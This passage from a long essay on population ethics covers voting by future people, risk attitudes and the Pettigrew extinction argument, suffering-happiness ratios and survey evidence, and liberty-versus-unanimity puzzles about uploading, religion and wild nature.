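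Under his framework, it would be wrong to turn an existing paradise into a larger, less happy population against the wishes of the people living there. The theories give different answers only when the choice is between two ways of filling an empty galaxy. It would also be wrong to make existing people extinct against their will to prevent future suffering.

Gloor's position depends on denying that there is an objectively correct axiology. A philosopher who thinks the total view is true will say that there is a fact about which appeal to grant, and that Gloor has only described what it is like not to know it. Gloor also concedes that the reach of minimal morality is vague and that Parfit's non-identity problem remains hard for his view.

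### Voters who exist because of the vote

A more direct way to include possible people would be to count the votes they would cast if they existed. But then the decision partly determines who the voters are. Suppose 8 billion people are alive now, of whom 40 per cent prefer Vast, 35 per cent Small and 25 per cent None. Suppose also that future people support the future they live in if their welfare is above zero, and would have preferred None if it is below zero.

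| Future chosen | Supporters alive now | Supporters it creates | All voters | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.8 billion | 9.9 billion | 18 billion | 71% |
| Vast | 3.2 billion | 10,000 billion | 10,008 billion | 99.95% |
| None | 2 billion | 0 | 8 billion | 25% |

Small and Vast would each have majority support once chosen, so majority approval doesn't determine which to choose. Picking the future with the larger majority would favour Vast mostly because it has more people, even if everyone alive today opposed it. Choosing None can never add supporters, because it creates nobody.

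Someone with enough control over how minds develop could create a future full of people who are constantly miserable but strongly prefer existing to not existing. Gloor's minimal morality forbids this, but forbidding it requires judging those lives by something other than what the people living them want.

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, has described a way to exploit the same weakness. In his scenario, a villain learns that a rival's AI is about to work out humanity's extrapolated preferences and act on them, as CEV proposes. He makes an enormous number of copies of his own mind, so that most of the preferences the AI consults are his.

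Counting only people who are alive now would stop future people from deciding the result, and Tännsjö is content with such an electorate. But the villain could still make his copies before the cutoff, unless the rule set a date he could not anticipate. Giving all his copies a single shared vote would work at first, but after a few decades of separate experiences they might have a fair claim to be different people. Restricting the vote to people alive now also leaves future people dependent on how much those voters care about them.

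The German philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that satisfying a preference has no value beyond avoiding its frustration. This view applies to future people without rewarding anyone for creating supporters. In his example, we paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but Fehige thinks we have done her no good. On his view, 10 trillion people who approve of Vast likewise add nothing in its favour.

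On Fehige's view, future people's frustrated preferences count against creating them. A person who gets everything they want except one thing only adds a little frustration to the world. So if we consider only future people, no future can be better than None. Present people may strongly prefer that humanity continue, and frustrating those preferences would count against None. But if each of the 10 trillion people in Vast had just one unfulfilled wish of similar strength, those wishes would outweigh the preferences of everyone alive today. Fehige's view stops the creation of supporters from deciding whether humanity should continue, but it requires accepting most of what antinatalists want.

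### Risk, and a case for hastening extinction

Real decisions change the chances of better and worse futures rather than selecting Small, Vast or None outright, so people who rank the futures identically can still disagree about what to do if their attitudes to risk differ. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that some attitudes to risk could make the total view a case for extinction.

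Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between a fund that makes extinction slightly less likely and a charity that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. He measures the value of four possible futures in years of extraordinarily happy human life. In the long, happy future, 10 billion people at a time live such lives for a billion years. The long, miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, but only a hundredth as likely. The fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion, and the charity does the reverse. The fund gains about a billion happy years by the usual standard of expected value, which multiplies each future's value by its probability and adds up the results.

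But Pettigrew says rational people need not choose the option with the highest expected value. A birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally may prefer a reserve where she is sure to see 49 to one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, although she would see 50 on average at the second. Pettigrew uses a theory developed by Lara Buchak, which lets cautious people give more weight to bad outcomes. An outcome's weight is calculated from the chance of doing at least that well and the chance of doing better. A cautious person shrinks both chances, for instance by raising them to the power of 1.5, and then subtracts the second result from the first. For someone who uses that power, an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none is worth the same as seeing about 35 for certain.

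Applying the same exponent to the four futures gives these contributions, in trillions of happy years.

| Future | Value | Probability | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | About 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | -10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | -1 | -1.5 |

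The total falls from about 99 trillion to about -1.1 trillion, so the cautious donor regards humanity's survival as a bad gamble and should give to the charity.

Pettigrew then extends the argument to donors who are not cautious. He imagines eight roped climbers who reach a dangerous stretch where one fall would injure them all. They agree on the odds, and on how good reaching the summit and how bad an injury would be, but three would turn back and five would go on. The leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone whose choice could harm a group should adopt the group's combined attitude to risk, giving extra weight to its more cautious members. If future people are also cautious on the whole, then even a donor who enjoys risk should favour a peaceful extinction. Pettigrew remains neutral on whether to accept this conclusion, but he expects many readers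 to take it as a reason to reject the total view or the moral theory behind it.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) asks what it means to respect a group's attitudes to risk. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each have a welfare of 5. We could instead toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both are cautious and weight winning by the square of its probability, so each values the toss at a quarter of 11, or 2.75, and would refuse it. Pettigrew's method adds up welfare within each outcome before considering risk. It recommends the toss because total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11. Mogensen argues that this choice can't be justified as respecting the two people's attitudes to risk, since both would refuse the toss, though he doesn't claim that the choice is wrong.

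Respecting people's preferences would mean working out what the gamble is worth to each person and then combining the results. Someone who cares only about the total can't accept that method, because here it rules out an option that is sure to produce more welfare. The method also fails when the population varies, because a person who might never exist has no level of welfare in some of the outcomes, so we can't calculate what the gamble is worth to them.

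Mogensen considers several repairs. One counts only people who are certain to exist, which leaves out nearly everyone in the long-term future. Another treats non-existence as a welfare of zero, so that everyone has a welfare level in every outcome, but he finds it incredible that people who don't exist have one. A third works out what a gamble is worth to the members of each possible population, assuming that population exists, and then weighs the populations by risk. His test case for this repair is a gamble with three equally likely outcomes. Adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome, and changing nothing else, lowers the gamble's value from about 6.7 to 4.6. He knows of no principle that gives acceptable results when populations vary and also respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed.

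Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), a reply published in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, questions whether other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. Most of us would agree that the lead climber should turn back, but perhaps only because she shouldn't expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

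Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that attitudes to risk bring back the problem of created voters. In one of their cases, a parent can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child who is certain to be moderately satisfied. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one would grow up to love risk. If the parent has the earlier child, that child's attitude favours having waited, but if the parent waits, the later child's attitude favours having gone ahead, so either choice turns out to be wrong.

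One could instead judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce, but this rule can recommend the worse option. Suppose the parent faces the same gamble in a suburb or a city. A child's life would be slightly better in the suburb whichever way the gamble turns out, but only a city child would grow up to love risk. The rule recommends the city, because the child there would think more highly of the gamble.

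Their last objection applies even to people who think avoiding a long, miserable future matters more than anything else. They could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, making a good future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also consider it unrealistic that Pettigrew's charity would work peacefully, because so many people want children. Any serious attempt to end humanity would probably be violent, and if it failed, it could leave the survivors closer to the miserable future it was meant to prevent.

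## How much happiness makes up for suffering

In the running example, the total-view voters let one unit of happiness cancel one unit of suffering, while the suffering-focused voters give happiness no weight. Other people fall in between, and might count suffering ten or ten thousand times as heavily as happiness. Whether they think a future is worth having can depend on this ratio.

In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus distinguishes two ratios: how much happiness a person requires to make up for each unit of suffering, and how much happiness that person expects the future to contain for each unit of suffering. If the expected ratio is higher than the required one, the person should think the future is good on balance.

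Suppose everyone agrees that a future will contain 1,000 happy lives for every miserable life of equal intensity. Somebody who requires 10 happy lives per miserable one will think this future good, and somebody who requires 10,000 will think it bad. Anyone who believes that such suffering cannot be outweighed will also think it bad, however many happy lives it contains. The same comparison applies to Small, which has 99 units of happiness for each unit of suffering (891 to 9), and to Vast, which has about 11,000 (10,000 to 0.9).

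| Ratio required | 1,000 to 1 | Small (99 to 1) | Vast (11,000 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good | Good |
| 10 | Good | Good | Good |
| 10,000 | Bad | Bad | Good |
| None is enough | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A voter who requires 10,000 times as much happiness as suffering ranks Vast first, None second and Small last, an order that doesn't match any of the three groups. As people give more weight to suffering, they start to prefer None to Small long before they prefer None to Vast.

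### Equal weight, a ratio, or neither

The best argument for giving happiness and suffering equal weight relies on the judgment of the people who experience them. Suppose someone regards an hour of happiness and an hour of equally intense suffering as neutral overall, and thinks a little more happiness would make the whole experience worth having. An onlooker who calls that experience bad is overruling the judgment of the only person who has to go through it.

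This argument is weaker when the happiness and the suffering belong to different people. The miserable people in Small get nothing from the happiness of the other 9.9 billion. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* adds, much as Benatar does, that the absence of pleasure is not a problem if nobody exists to be deprived of it.

Giving suffering more weight than happiness seems to fit how people think about the worst experiences, since few would accept an hour of torture in return for an hour of bliss. But someone who weighs them equally can reply that torture is more intense than any bliss. Caviola and colleagues suggest that evolution may have made the worst suffering more intense than the best happiness, because failing to avoid a danger can be fatal, while missing an opportunity rarely is.

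A more serious objection is that the ratio may not measure anything. Althaus thinks there are probably no objective units of happiness or suffering, so a ratio means little until we say which experiences it compares. He imagines a woman named Anna whose preferences don't fit any single ratio. She would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour.

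The ratio could also rise with the size of the population. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that each extra happy life plausibly adds less value than the one before, and he seems sympathetic to the idea that the badness of extra suffering does not diminish in the same way. Parfit saw some appeal in this combination but rejected it because of its implications. If the value of happiness levels off completely, any population with a fixed share of miserable lives becomes bad once it is large enough, even if that share is one in a billion.

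The remaining position is that some suffering cannot be outweighed at all. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives it from two premises that many people find plausible, although he does not endorse the conclusion:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives just below zero.
- However many happy people we add to a population, adding enough lives below zero along with them makes the outcome worse.

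He also assumes that all populations are comparable, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

The proof first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lives just below zero. Suppose it were no worse than a million of them. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten quadrillion lives just below zero, which contradicts the first premise. The second premise implies that, for any group of happy people, some number of lives just below zero would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those lives just below zero, so it outweighs the happy people too.

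The total view avoids this conclusion by rejecting the first premise. A trillion people at -1 have a total welfare of -1,000 billion, and ten billion people at -90 have -900 billion, so the total view ranks the trillion mildly unhappy people as the worse outcome. Multiplying all suffering by 10 or 10,000 doesn't change the ranking. Philosophers call this result the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and Mogensen says his argument may be a reason to accept it. Giving up comparability would help less, because there would still be some number of tortured lives, rather than a single one, that no amount of happiness could outweigh.

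The main objection to the position is that it seems to favour extinction, since somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life that bad. Mogensen replies that the threshold could be so low that perhaps no one will ever fall below it, and that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do. He still expects many people to find the implication unacceptable. The philosopher Simon Knutsson accepts a stronger view, on which positive welfare does not exist and the best population size is zero.

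Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" may seem to support the position. A whole city's happiness depends on one child's misery, and a few citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize with those who leave because the city wrongs the child by using her. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would happen to destroy the city's happiness. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld considered a similar case and reported that his reaction did not depend on anyone using the victim, so the two differ even though neither is missing a fact about the case.

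### What people answer

Caviola and colleagues ran one of the first systematic studies of public opinion on these trade-offs. All participants were Americans recruited online. The recruitment figures for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, not the 5,776 reported in the paper. After the researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks or rejected the assumptions, 4,191 remained.

The first experiment described a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy (a feeling like falling in love) and the rest extremely unhappy (a feeling like being tortured). Some participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. Others answered the same question about the share of happy time in each person's life. A second experiment varied the intensity of the happiness and suffering on a scale from -100 to +100. In a third,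 participants read that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equally intense, and that people in that world would consider an hour of one plus an hour of the other neutral overall.

| Happiness and suffering compared | Mean share required | Standard deviation | Happy for each unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love and torture, across people | 75.6% | 17.0 | 3.1 |
| Love and torture, within a life | 75.0% | 16.8 | 3.0 |
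| Both extreme | 72.0% | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| Both mild | 64.6% | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| Equally intense, across people | 61.8% | 12.7 | 1.6 |
| Equally intense, within a life | 60.4% | 13.5 | 1.5 |

The standard deviations show how widely people differed. If the answers to the first question roughly followed a bell curve, the middle two thirds ranged from about 1.4 to about 12 happy people for each unhappy one.

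More people gave happiness and suffering equal weight when they were told that the two were equally intense. In that experiment the most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51. When both were mild but participants were not told they were equal, only 20 per cent gave one of those answers. So part of the disagreement is probably about how bad suffering feels, which is a question of fact. But the average answer stayed above 60 per cent even when participants were told that the intensities were equal.

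Participants also don't seem to have multiplied numbers of people by levels of welfare. On the scale, +1 was very mild happiness and -100 was the worst suffering imaginable. If "mildly happy" meant +1, giving happiness and suffering equal weight would require at least 100 happy people for each person in extreme misery. Participants asked for 4.5 on average. Taken literally, that gives extreme suffering far less weight than the total view does.

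In two further experiments, participants rated how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding someone at +100 to a million neutral people scored 5.06 and adding someone at -100 scored 3.08, both about one point from the midpoint of 4. The effects were stronger in an empty world (5.64 and 2.38) and weaker in a world of 10 billion neutral people (4.74 and 3.14). The standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.2.

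On average, then, participants did not share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people, and they did not think adding a miserable person was worse than adding a happy person was good. Similarly, in an earlier study by Dean Spears, nearly 75 per cent of participants thought a possible child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to whether a couple should have the child, and only 15 per cent thought suffering alone was.

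### Totals, averages and reflection

Participants wanted both higher total happiness and higher average happiness. When the average was fixed, they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, with a mean of 5.12 on a scale where 7 was a strong preference for the larger population. This preference weakened as the populations grew, and they preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion (3.71). Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. The median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people. The instructions ruled out overcrowding, but some participants still worried about it.

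When total happiness was the same, people strongly preferred a population of 4,000 at happiness level +60 to one of 6,000 at +40. The mean rating was 2.35, where 1 was the strongest preference for the smaller population.

Participants in two experiments chose between a better average and a better total. Some were told to follow their gut reaction and others to "think long and hard". In the table below, 1 is the strongest preference for the better average, 7 is the strongest preference for the better total, and 4 means the two are equally good.

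| Choice | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at +100, or 100,000 at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 1,000 at +100, or 100,000 at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 1,000 at +100, or 1 billion at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 at +100, with or without 1,000 more at +10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 at -100, with or without 1,000 more at -90 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

In the last row, participants tended to prefer the world with an extra thousand people in near-total misery, because those people raised the average. Yet when asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who were less miserable than average, most of the same participants leaned towards calling it bad. 35 per cent of those asked about unhappy populations contradicted themselves in this way.

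Asking people to reflect moved their average answers towards the total view, and Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people might support a broadly total view after careful thought, but the evidence is thin. The instruction to reflect accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers, and its effect was not statistically significant for the miserable worlds. Even the reflective group leaned towards 1,000 people at +100 over a billion at +50, though the total view's answer is much easier to accept there than in Vast, where nearly everyone is at +1.

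The standard deviations in this table are between 1.7 and 2.2 on a seven-point scale, so many people's answers were far from the mean. In the versions that added 1,000 people at +10 or -10, 40 per cent gave the most extreme answer in favour of the average and 7 per cent gave the one most in favour of the total. With +90 or -90, the shares were 17 and 16 per cent.

### Criticisms of the experiments

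In 2025, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper. David Reinstein, The Unjournal's manager, called the work a strong start but said it needs to be repeated with other wordings and in other countries.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, rates the research highly but notes that the wording of the questions may have affected the results. The researchers asked what share of happy people would make a world positive, but not what share of unhappy people would make it negative. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, but calls a world positive or negative only when one clearly outweighs the other, might answer 75 per cent to either question. That would explain why suffering seemed to weigh more in the first three experiments but not in the ones about adding a person. The explanation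 fits less well with the third experiment, where many people answered 51 per cent, but only asking the reverse question could show whether it is correct.

The anonymous *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) is more critical. It objects that the design forces people to think like utilitarians, and that their answers may be random or reflect what they consider appropriate to say. The study also excludes people who reject its assumptions, even though they may have good reasons to. In the experiment on miserable worlds, for instance, 67 people did not accept the assumption that lives below zero are not worth living.

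The evaluator also notes that many participants got the arithmetic wrong. Only 47 per cent saw that 4,000 people at a welfare level of 60 have the same total welfare as 6,000 at 40. Caviola and colleagues had reported this themselves and found the same pattern of preferences among participants who answered correctly. The answers also changed too regularly with the intensity of the suffering to be purely random. The comparisons between versions therefore seem more reliable than any exact ratio, such as three happy people for each unhappy one.

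### The ratio of 100 to 1

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* claims a much higher ratio, with people on average requiring about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. The figure comes from a pilot study of 172 people in the supplementary materials to Caviola and colleagues' paper. The researchers asked how many generally happy people a new world with 10 generally suffering people would need before participants would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000.

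The main paper does not give the 100 to 1 figure and reports only that participants required more happiness when asked about pushing a button than when asked about the value of the population. The 100 to 1 and 3 to 1 ratios measure different things, because someone can think a world is good on balance and still refuse to create the people who suffer in it. The 100 to 1 ratio is also a median, so at least half the participants would have accepted that ratio or a lower one.

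An average would be even less informative, because some people accept no ratio. In a survey of 99 people that the Center cites, about 45 per cent said no number of extra happy years would persuade them to go through one minute of extreme suffering. Suppose ten people state the ratio they require. Four say 1, three say 10, one says 10,000, and two say no ratio is enough. Only the first eight answers can be averaged, and their average is about 1,254. By that standard, a future with 1,000 happy lives for each miserable one looks bad, even though seven of the ten people think it good. If the person who said 10,000 had said a million, the average would rise to about 125,000, although nobody's opinion of that future would have changed.

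Asking for percentages, as the first three experiments did, hides the problem. A person who accepts no ratio can answer 100 per cent, and that answer is averaged with the rest. If half the participants had answered 50 per cent and half 100, the mean would have been 75 per cent, or three happy people for each unhappy one, a ratio none of them chose. Answers in the first experiment varied too little for a split that extreme, but one could not tell that from the mean alone.

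The median works better, and for the ten people it is 10. But it doesn't show that two of them would reject every ratio, and it can change abruptly. If slightly more people had refused in the survey of 99, the median answer would have been that no number of happy years is enough. Reporting what share of people would accept a particular future is more informative, because people who accept no ratio can be counted too.

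## How other people should live: enhancement, religion and wild nature

The figures for Small, Vast and None leave out what the people in those futures are like. A voter who ranks Small first might change her mind if she learned that its 10 billion people are all computer copies of human brains, or that none of them has heard of her religion. She might care a great deal about this even though she would not be alive to see it.

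People care in this way about technologies that would change human beings, about the future of their religion, and about whether anyone should intervene in wild nature. A survey of academic philosophers touches on all three subjects. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers to take it online in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23 per cent) finished.

| Question | Share who accept or lean towards each answer |
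|---|---|
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 44.9%, no 41.3% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes 64.2%, no 19.5% |
| If a digital emulation replaces a person's brain, does the person survive? | Yes 27.5%, no 54.2% |
| Is there a God? | Yes 18.9%, no 66.9% |
| Should environmental ethics be centred on human beings? | Yes 42.2%, no 50.7% |

The rest gave some other answer. Everyone saw the question about God, but the other questions went only to a random sixth of the participants and to anyone who volunteered to answer more, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented. Philosophers also differ greatly from the general public, as the figure for atheism suggests.

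### Longer lives, enhanced bodies and uploaded minds

Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They hope for much longer lives, stronger bodies and minds, and eventually uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Their opponents want people to remain recognisably human. Some would refuse these technologies only for themselves, while others want nobody to use them.

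Part of this dispute is factual. Nobody knows how safe the technologies would be, who could afford them, or whether very old people would hold on to power and block change. Longer lives would also leave room for fewer births. If a planet can support 10 billion people and they live for 80 years, 125 million babies can be born each year without the population growing, compared with only 10 million if people live for 1,000 years.

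Over a thousand years, the planet could have 125 billion people with ordinary lifespans or 10 billion with very long ones. Both sides can accept these figures and still disagree about which outcome is better. If every year of life is equally good, the two outcomes are equally good on the total view, but the long lives are better on the average view because each person gets more out of life.

The case for enhancement depends a lot on whether one person's gain is another's loss. Being tall is an advantage in basketball only if other players are shorter, whereas resistance to a disease is useful even if everyone has it. Evidence that most enhancements are like disease resistance could reassure a parent who opposes genetic enhancement because she fears her children would need it just to keep up. It would not persuade someone who thinks parents should never choose their children's traits.

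The philosophers were almost evenly split on whether they would choose immortality, but someone who would refuse it for themselves might be quite happy for others to accept it. The question about genetic engineering is closer to the dispute, since it concerns what is permissible for anyone. Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

Whether a person survives uploading may not be a factual question in the ordinary sense. Two people could watch the same scan, hear the program say it is their old friend, and still disagree about whether their friend is alive. About twice as many philosophers thought the person would die as thought the person would survive. Anyone who thinks the person dies would conclude that everybody would be dead in a world where everybody had uploaded. If the programs also have no experiences, a version of Vast with 10 trillion uploaded people is the same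 as None, except that computers are still running.

### The survival and spread of a religion

Many believers want their religion to reach everyone. Others would be content if their own community lasted, and some secular people hope religion will fade away.

People disagree about spreading a religion mostly because they disagree about what is true. If everyone knew that there was a God and that only believers would be saved, few of today's atheists would object to missionaries, and if everyone knew that this was false, missionaries would not need to convert people to save them. The dispute about how much happiness makes up for suffering is different because it is not mostly about facts. Even so, no evidence available today would persuade both sides of the religious dispute.

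Even if that disagreement were resolved, people might still want a religious community to survive, because they can love a religion's language, music and customs without believing its doctrines. But a religious community survives only if enough of its children stay, so wanting it to survive also involves a preference about how other people live.

John Locke argued that forcing people to worship is pointless because only sincere belief can save them. This is a good argument against forcing adults to convert, but it is weaker over several generations, because a ruler could reply that the converts' grandchildren will believe sincerely. The grandchildren would probably also approve of the original coercion. But their approval can't show that the coercion was right, since the descendants of people forced into any other religion might approve too.

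### Wild nature and the suffering in it

Wild animals suffer from hunger, parasites, disease and predators. Some people hope that humanity will one day reduce this suffering, for instance by vaccinating wild animals or limiting their fertility. Others want wild places left alone, partly because they value places that nobody manages. The choice could affect many more animals if people settle other planets and take ecosystems with them.

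The amount of suffering in wild nature depends heavily on whether very young animals can suffer. Suppose a pair of fish produces 10,000 young. If the population is stable, two on average will live long enough to replace their parents, and the other 9,998 will die early. If newly hatched fish can suffer and most die painfully, there are about 5,000 bad lives for each one that might be good. If they feel nothing, there may be very little suffering in the river. In the survey, 65 per cent of philosophers thought some fish are conscious, compared with 89 per cent for cats, 35 per cent for flies and 24 per cent for worms.

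It is also unclear whether intervention would work. Removing predators could leave their prey to starve, so someone who wants to help wild animals may still oppose every current plan.

Suppose everyone agreed that fish suffer and that we could help them safely. Someone who values wildness for its own sake could still oppose doing so. We can't learn how common this view is from the survey question on environmental ethics, because it groups together everyone who looks beyond human interests. A person who cares about each fish and a person who cares about the river would both count as rejecting a human-centred ethics, though they would disagree about whether to help the fish.

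### When liberty conflicts with unanimity

The economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small amount of liberty can conflict with what everybody wants. This complicates the obvious solution for religion and uploading, which is to let people decide for themselves. That solution helps less with wild animals, which can't tell us whether they want to be managed.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would like your walls to be white. Sen shows that no rule for making collective judgements can meet three conditions:

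- *Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers one option to another, it is the better option for society.
- *Liberalism.* At least two people each have some personal matter on which their own preference determines which of two options is better for society.
- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works whatever preferences people happen to have.

A case about uploading shows why. Ann wants nobody to upload, and Ben wants everybody to. Each cares twice as much about the other's choice as about their own. Ann loses one point if she uploads and two if Ben does. Ben gains one point if he uploads and two if Ann does.

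| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uploads | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ann uploads | -1 | 2 |
| Only Ben uploads | -2 | 1 |
| Both upload | -3 | 3 |

The points only show the order in which Ann and Ben rank the outcomes. The contradiction follows in four steps:

1. Whether Ann uploads is her own business. If Ben uploads, she would rather not, so "only Ben" is better than "both".
2. Whether Ben uploads is his own business. If Ann uploads, he would like to as well, so "both" is better than "only Ann".
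3. Ann and Ben both prefer "only Ann" to "only Ben", since Ann gets -1 instead of -2 and Ben gets 2 instead of 1. By the Pareto principle, "only Ann" is better than "only Ben".
4. So "only Ben" is better than "both", which is better than "only Ann", which is better than "only Ben". This is a cycle.

"Neither" is worse than "only Ben", because Ben would still like to upload if Ann doesn't. Each of the four outcomes is therefore worse than at least one other.

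If Ann and Ben are free to choose, Ben will upload and Ann will not. Both would prefer that Ann upload and Ben not, even though neither wants that for themselves. Sen's example was the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which a prude would rather read himself than leave to somebody who would enjoy it. A critic writing on the economics website Econlib thinks Sen wanted to "lay a depth charge under classical liberalism".

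The liberty condition is so weak that it is hard to blame it for the conflict with the Pareto principle. *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) describes it as the idea that every individual has at least some rights. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold in every case, though he admitted that there is something very central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite conclusion from similar conflicts. They argue that following any notion of fairness based on more than people's welfare will sometimes make everyone worse off, so we should give up such notions.

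In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the law professor Howard Chang (2000) looks for a middle course, arguing that people should be able to give up their rights by agreement. For example, Ann could promise to upload on condition that Ben never does. Both would prefer the result, and nobody would have forced them. Chang holds that rights protect a person who wants to use them against others, but that unanimous preferences take priority.

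This bargain works in theory for two people. In practice, somebody would have to stop Ben from uploading after Ann had kept her side of it. If Ann thinks uploading is death, she would also be giving up her life to prevent Ben from giving up his. And most of the people whose way of life is in dispute don't exist yet, so they can't agree to one.

Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who understand the same events differently. Individual rights can therefore still conflict with the Pareto principle when either Ann or Ben sees a death and the other sees a longer life.

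### Leaving out preferences about other people

The conflict disappears if we count only what Ann and Ben want for themselves. Ann then loses one point if she uploads, Ben gains one if he does, and neither's score depends on the other's choice. "Only Ben" gives each of them the best result they can get. Both also prefer it to "only Ann", so it satisfies both unanimity and liberty.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this way of counting in a 1976 article about law school admissions in The New York Review of Books. Texas had refused to admit a student because he was black, and the University of Washington had turned down a white applicant whom it would have admitted as a member of certain minority groups. Dworkin wanted to explain why the first decision was unjust and the second was not.

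Dworkin contrasts external preferences with personal ones, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. Satisfying as many preferences as possible seems to treat people as equals because everyone's wishes count the same, but counting external preferences makes a person's chances depend partly on how much others like or respect them. The defence of segregation relied on external preferences, whereas Washington could defend its policy without them.

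One of Dworkin's examples is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Suppose 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 would use neither but admire athletes. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins 50 to 40. If the 20 admirers' preferences also count, the pool wins 60 to 50. Dworkin calls this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as their own.

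The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences is a kind of undercounting, because the town ignores the 20 admirers' wish, which is as strong as anyone else's. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting is circular, since it sounds right only to somebody who already thinks the admirers' preferences should not count. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase to summarize his argument, not to make it.

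Dworkin argues that some external preferences contradict the reason for counting preferences at all. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Officials who count everyone's preferences equally do so because they think people matter equally. They must therefore regard the Nazi's view as false, and Dworkin thinks they can't consistently help put it into practice.

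Chang replies that this is awkward but not contradictory. An official can believe that a view is wrong, try to talk people out of it, and still count their preferences. He also points out that Dworkin's argument would require officials to ignore preferences based on any moral theory that competes with their own, including decent theories as well as Nazism. In the running example, an official who held the total view would have to ignore 60 per cent of the voters.

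The political theorist Robert Goodin makes a more general proposal, which he calls input filters, under which a society would remove certain classes of preferences before adding up the rest. Goodin thinks the procedure itself can justify this, because choosing to add up preferences already affects which ones can count.

Chang discusses several filters of this kind. The economist John Harsanyi would remove sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because the goodwill we owe other people gives us no reason to help them hurt someone else. Harsanyi at first kept altruistic preferences, such as caring more about one's own family, but later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be removed. He would also count people's extrapolated preferences rather than their actual ones. This would remove factual disagreement from disputes such as the one over wild animals, but not disagreement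 about the value of wildness.

### What the exclusion removes

Excluding external preferences gives the right answer about religious coercion. Suppose a government could force one person to convert. That person would lose 100 points, and each member of the majority would gain one point from knowing about it. If all these preferences count in full, a majority of 101 is enough to justify the conversion. Giving external preferences a tenth of their normal weight only raises the number to 1,001. As Chang notes in a similar case about genocide, a large enough majority can overcome any discount, so the person is only fully protected if external preferences have zero weight.

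Dworkin gives a white student's wish for white classmates as an example of a preference that is hard to classify. It concerns the student's own company, but it usually rests on contempt for black people, and Dworkin would not count it. A wish to live among people of the same religion is similarly hard to classify, though it may not rest on contempt.

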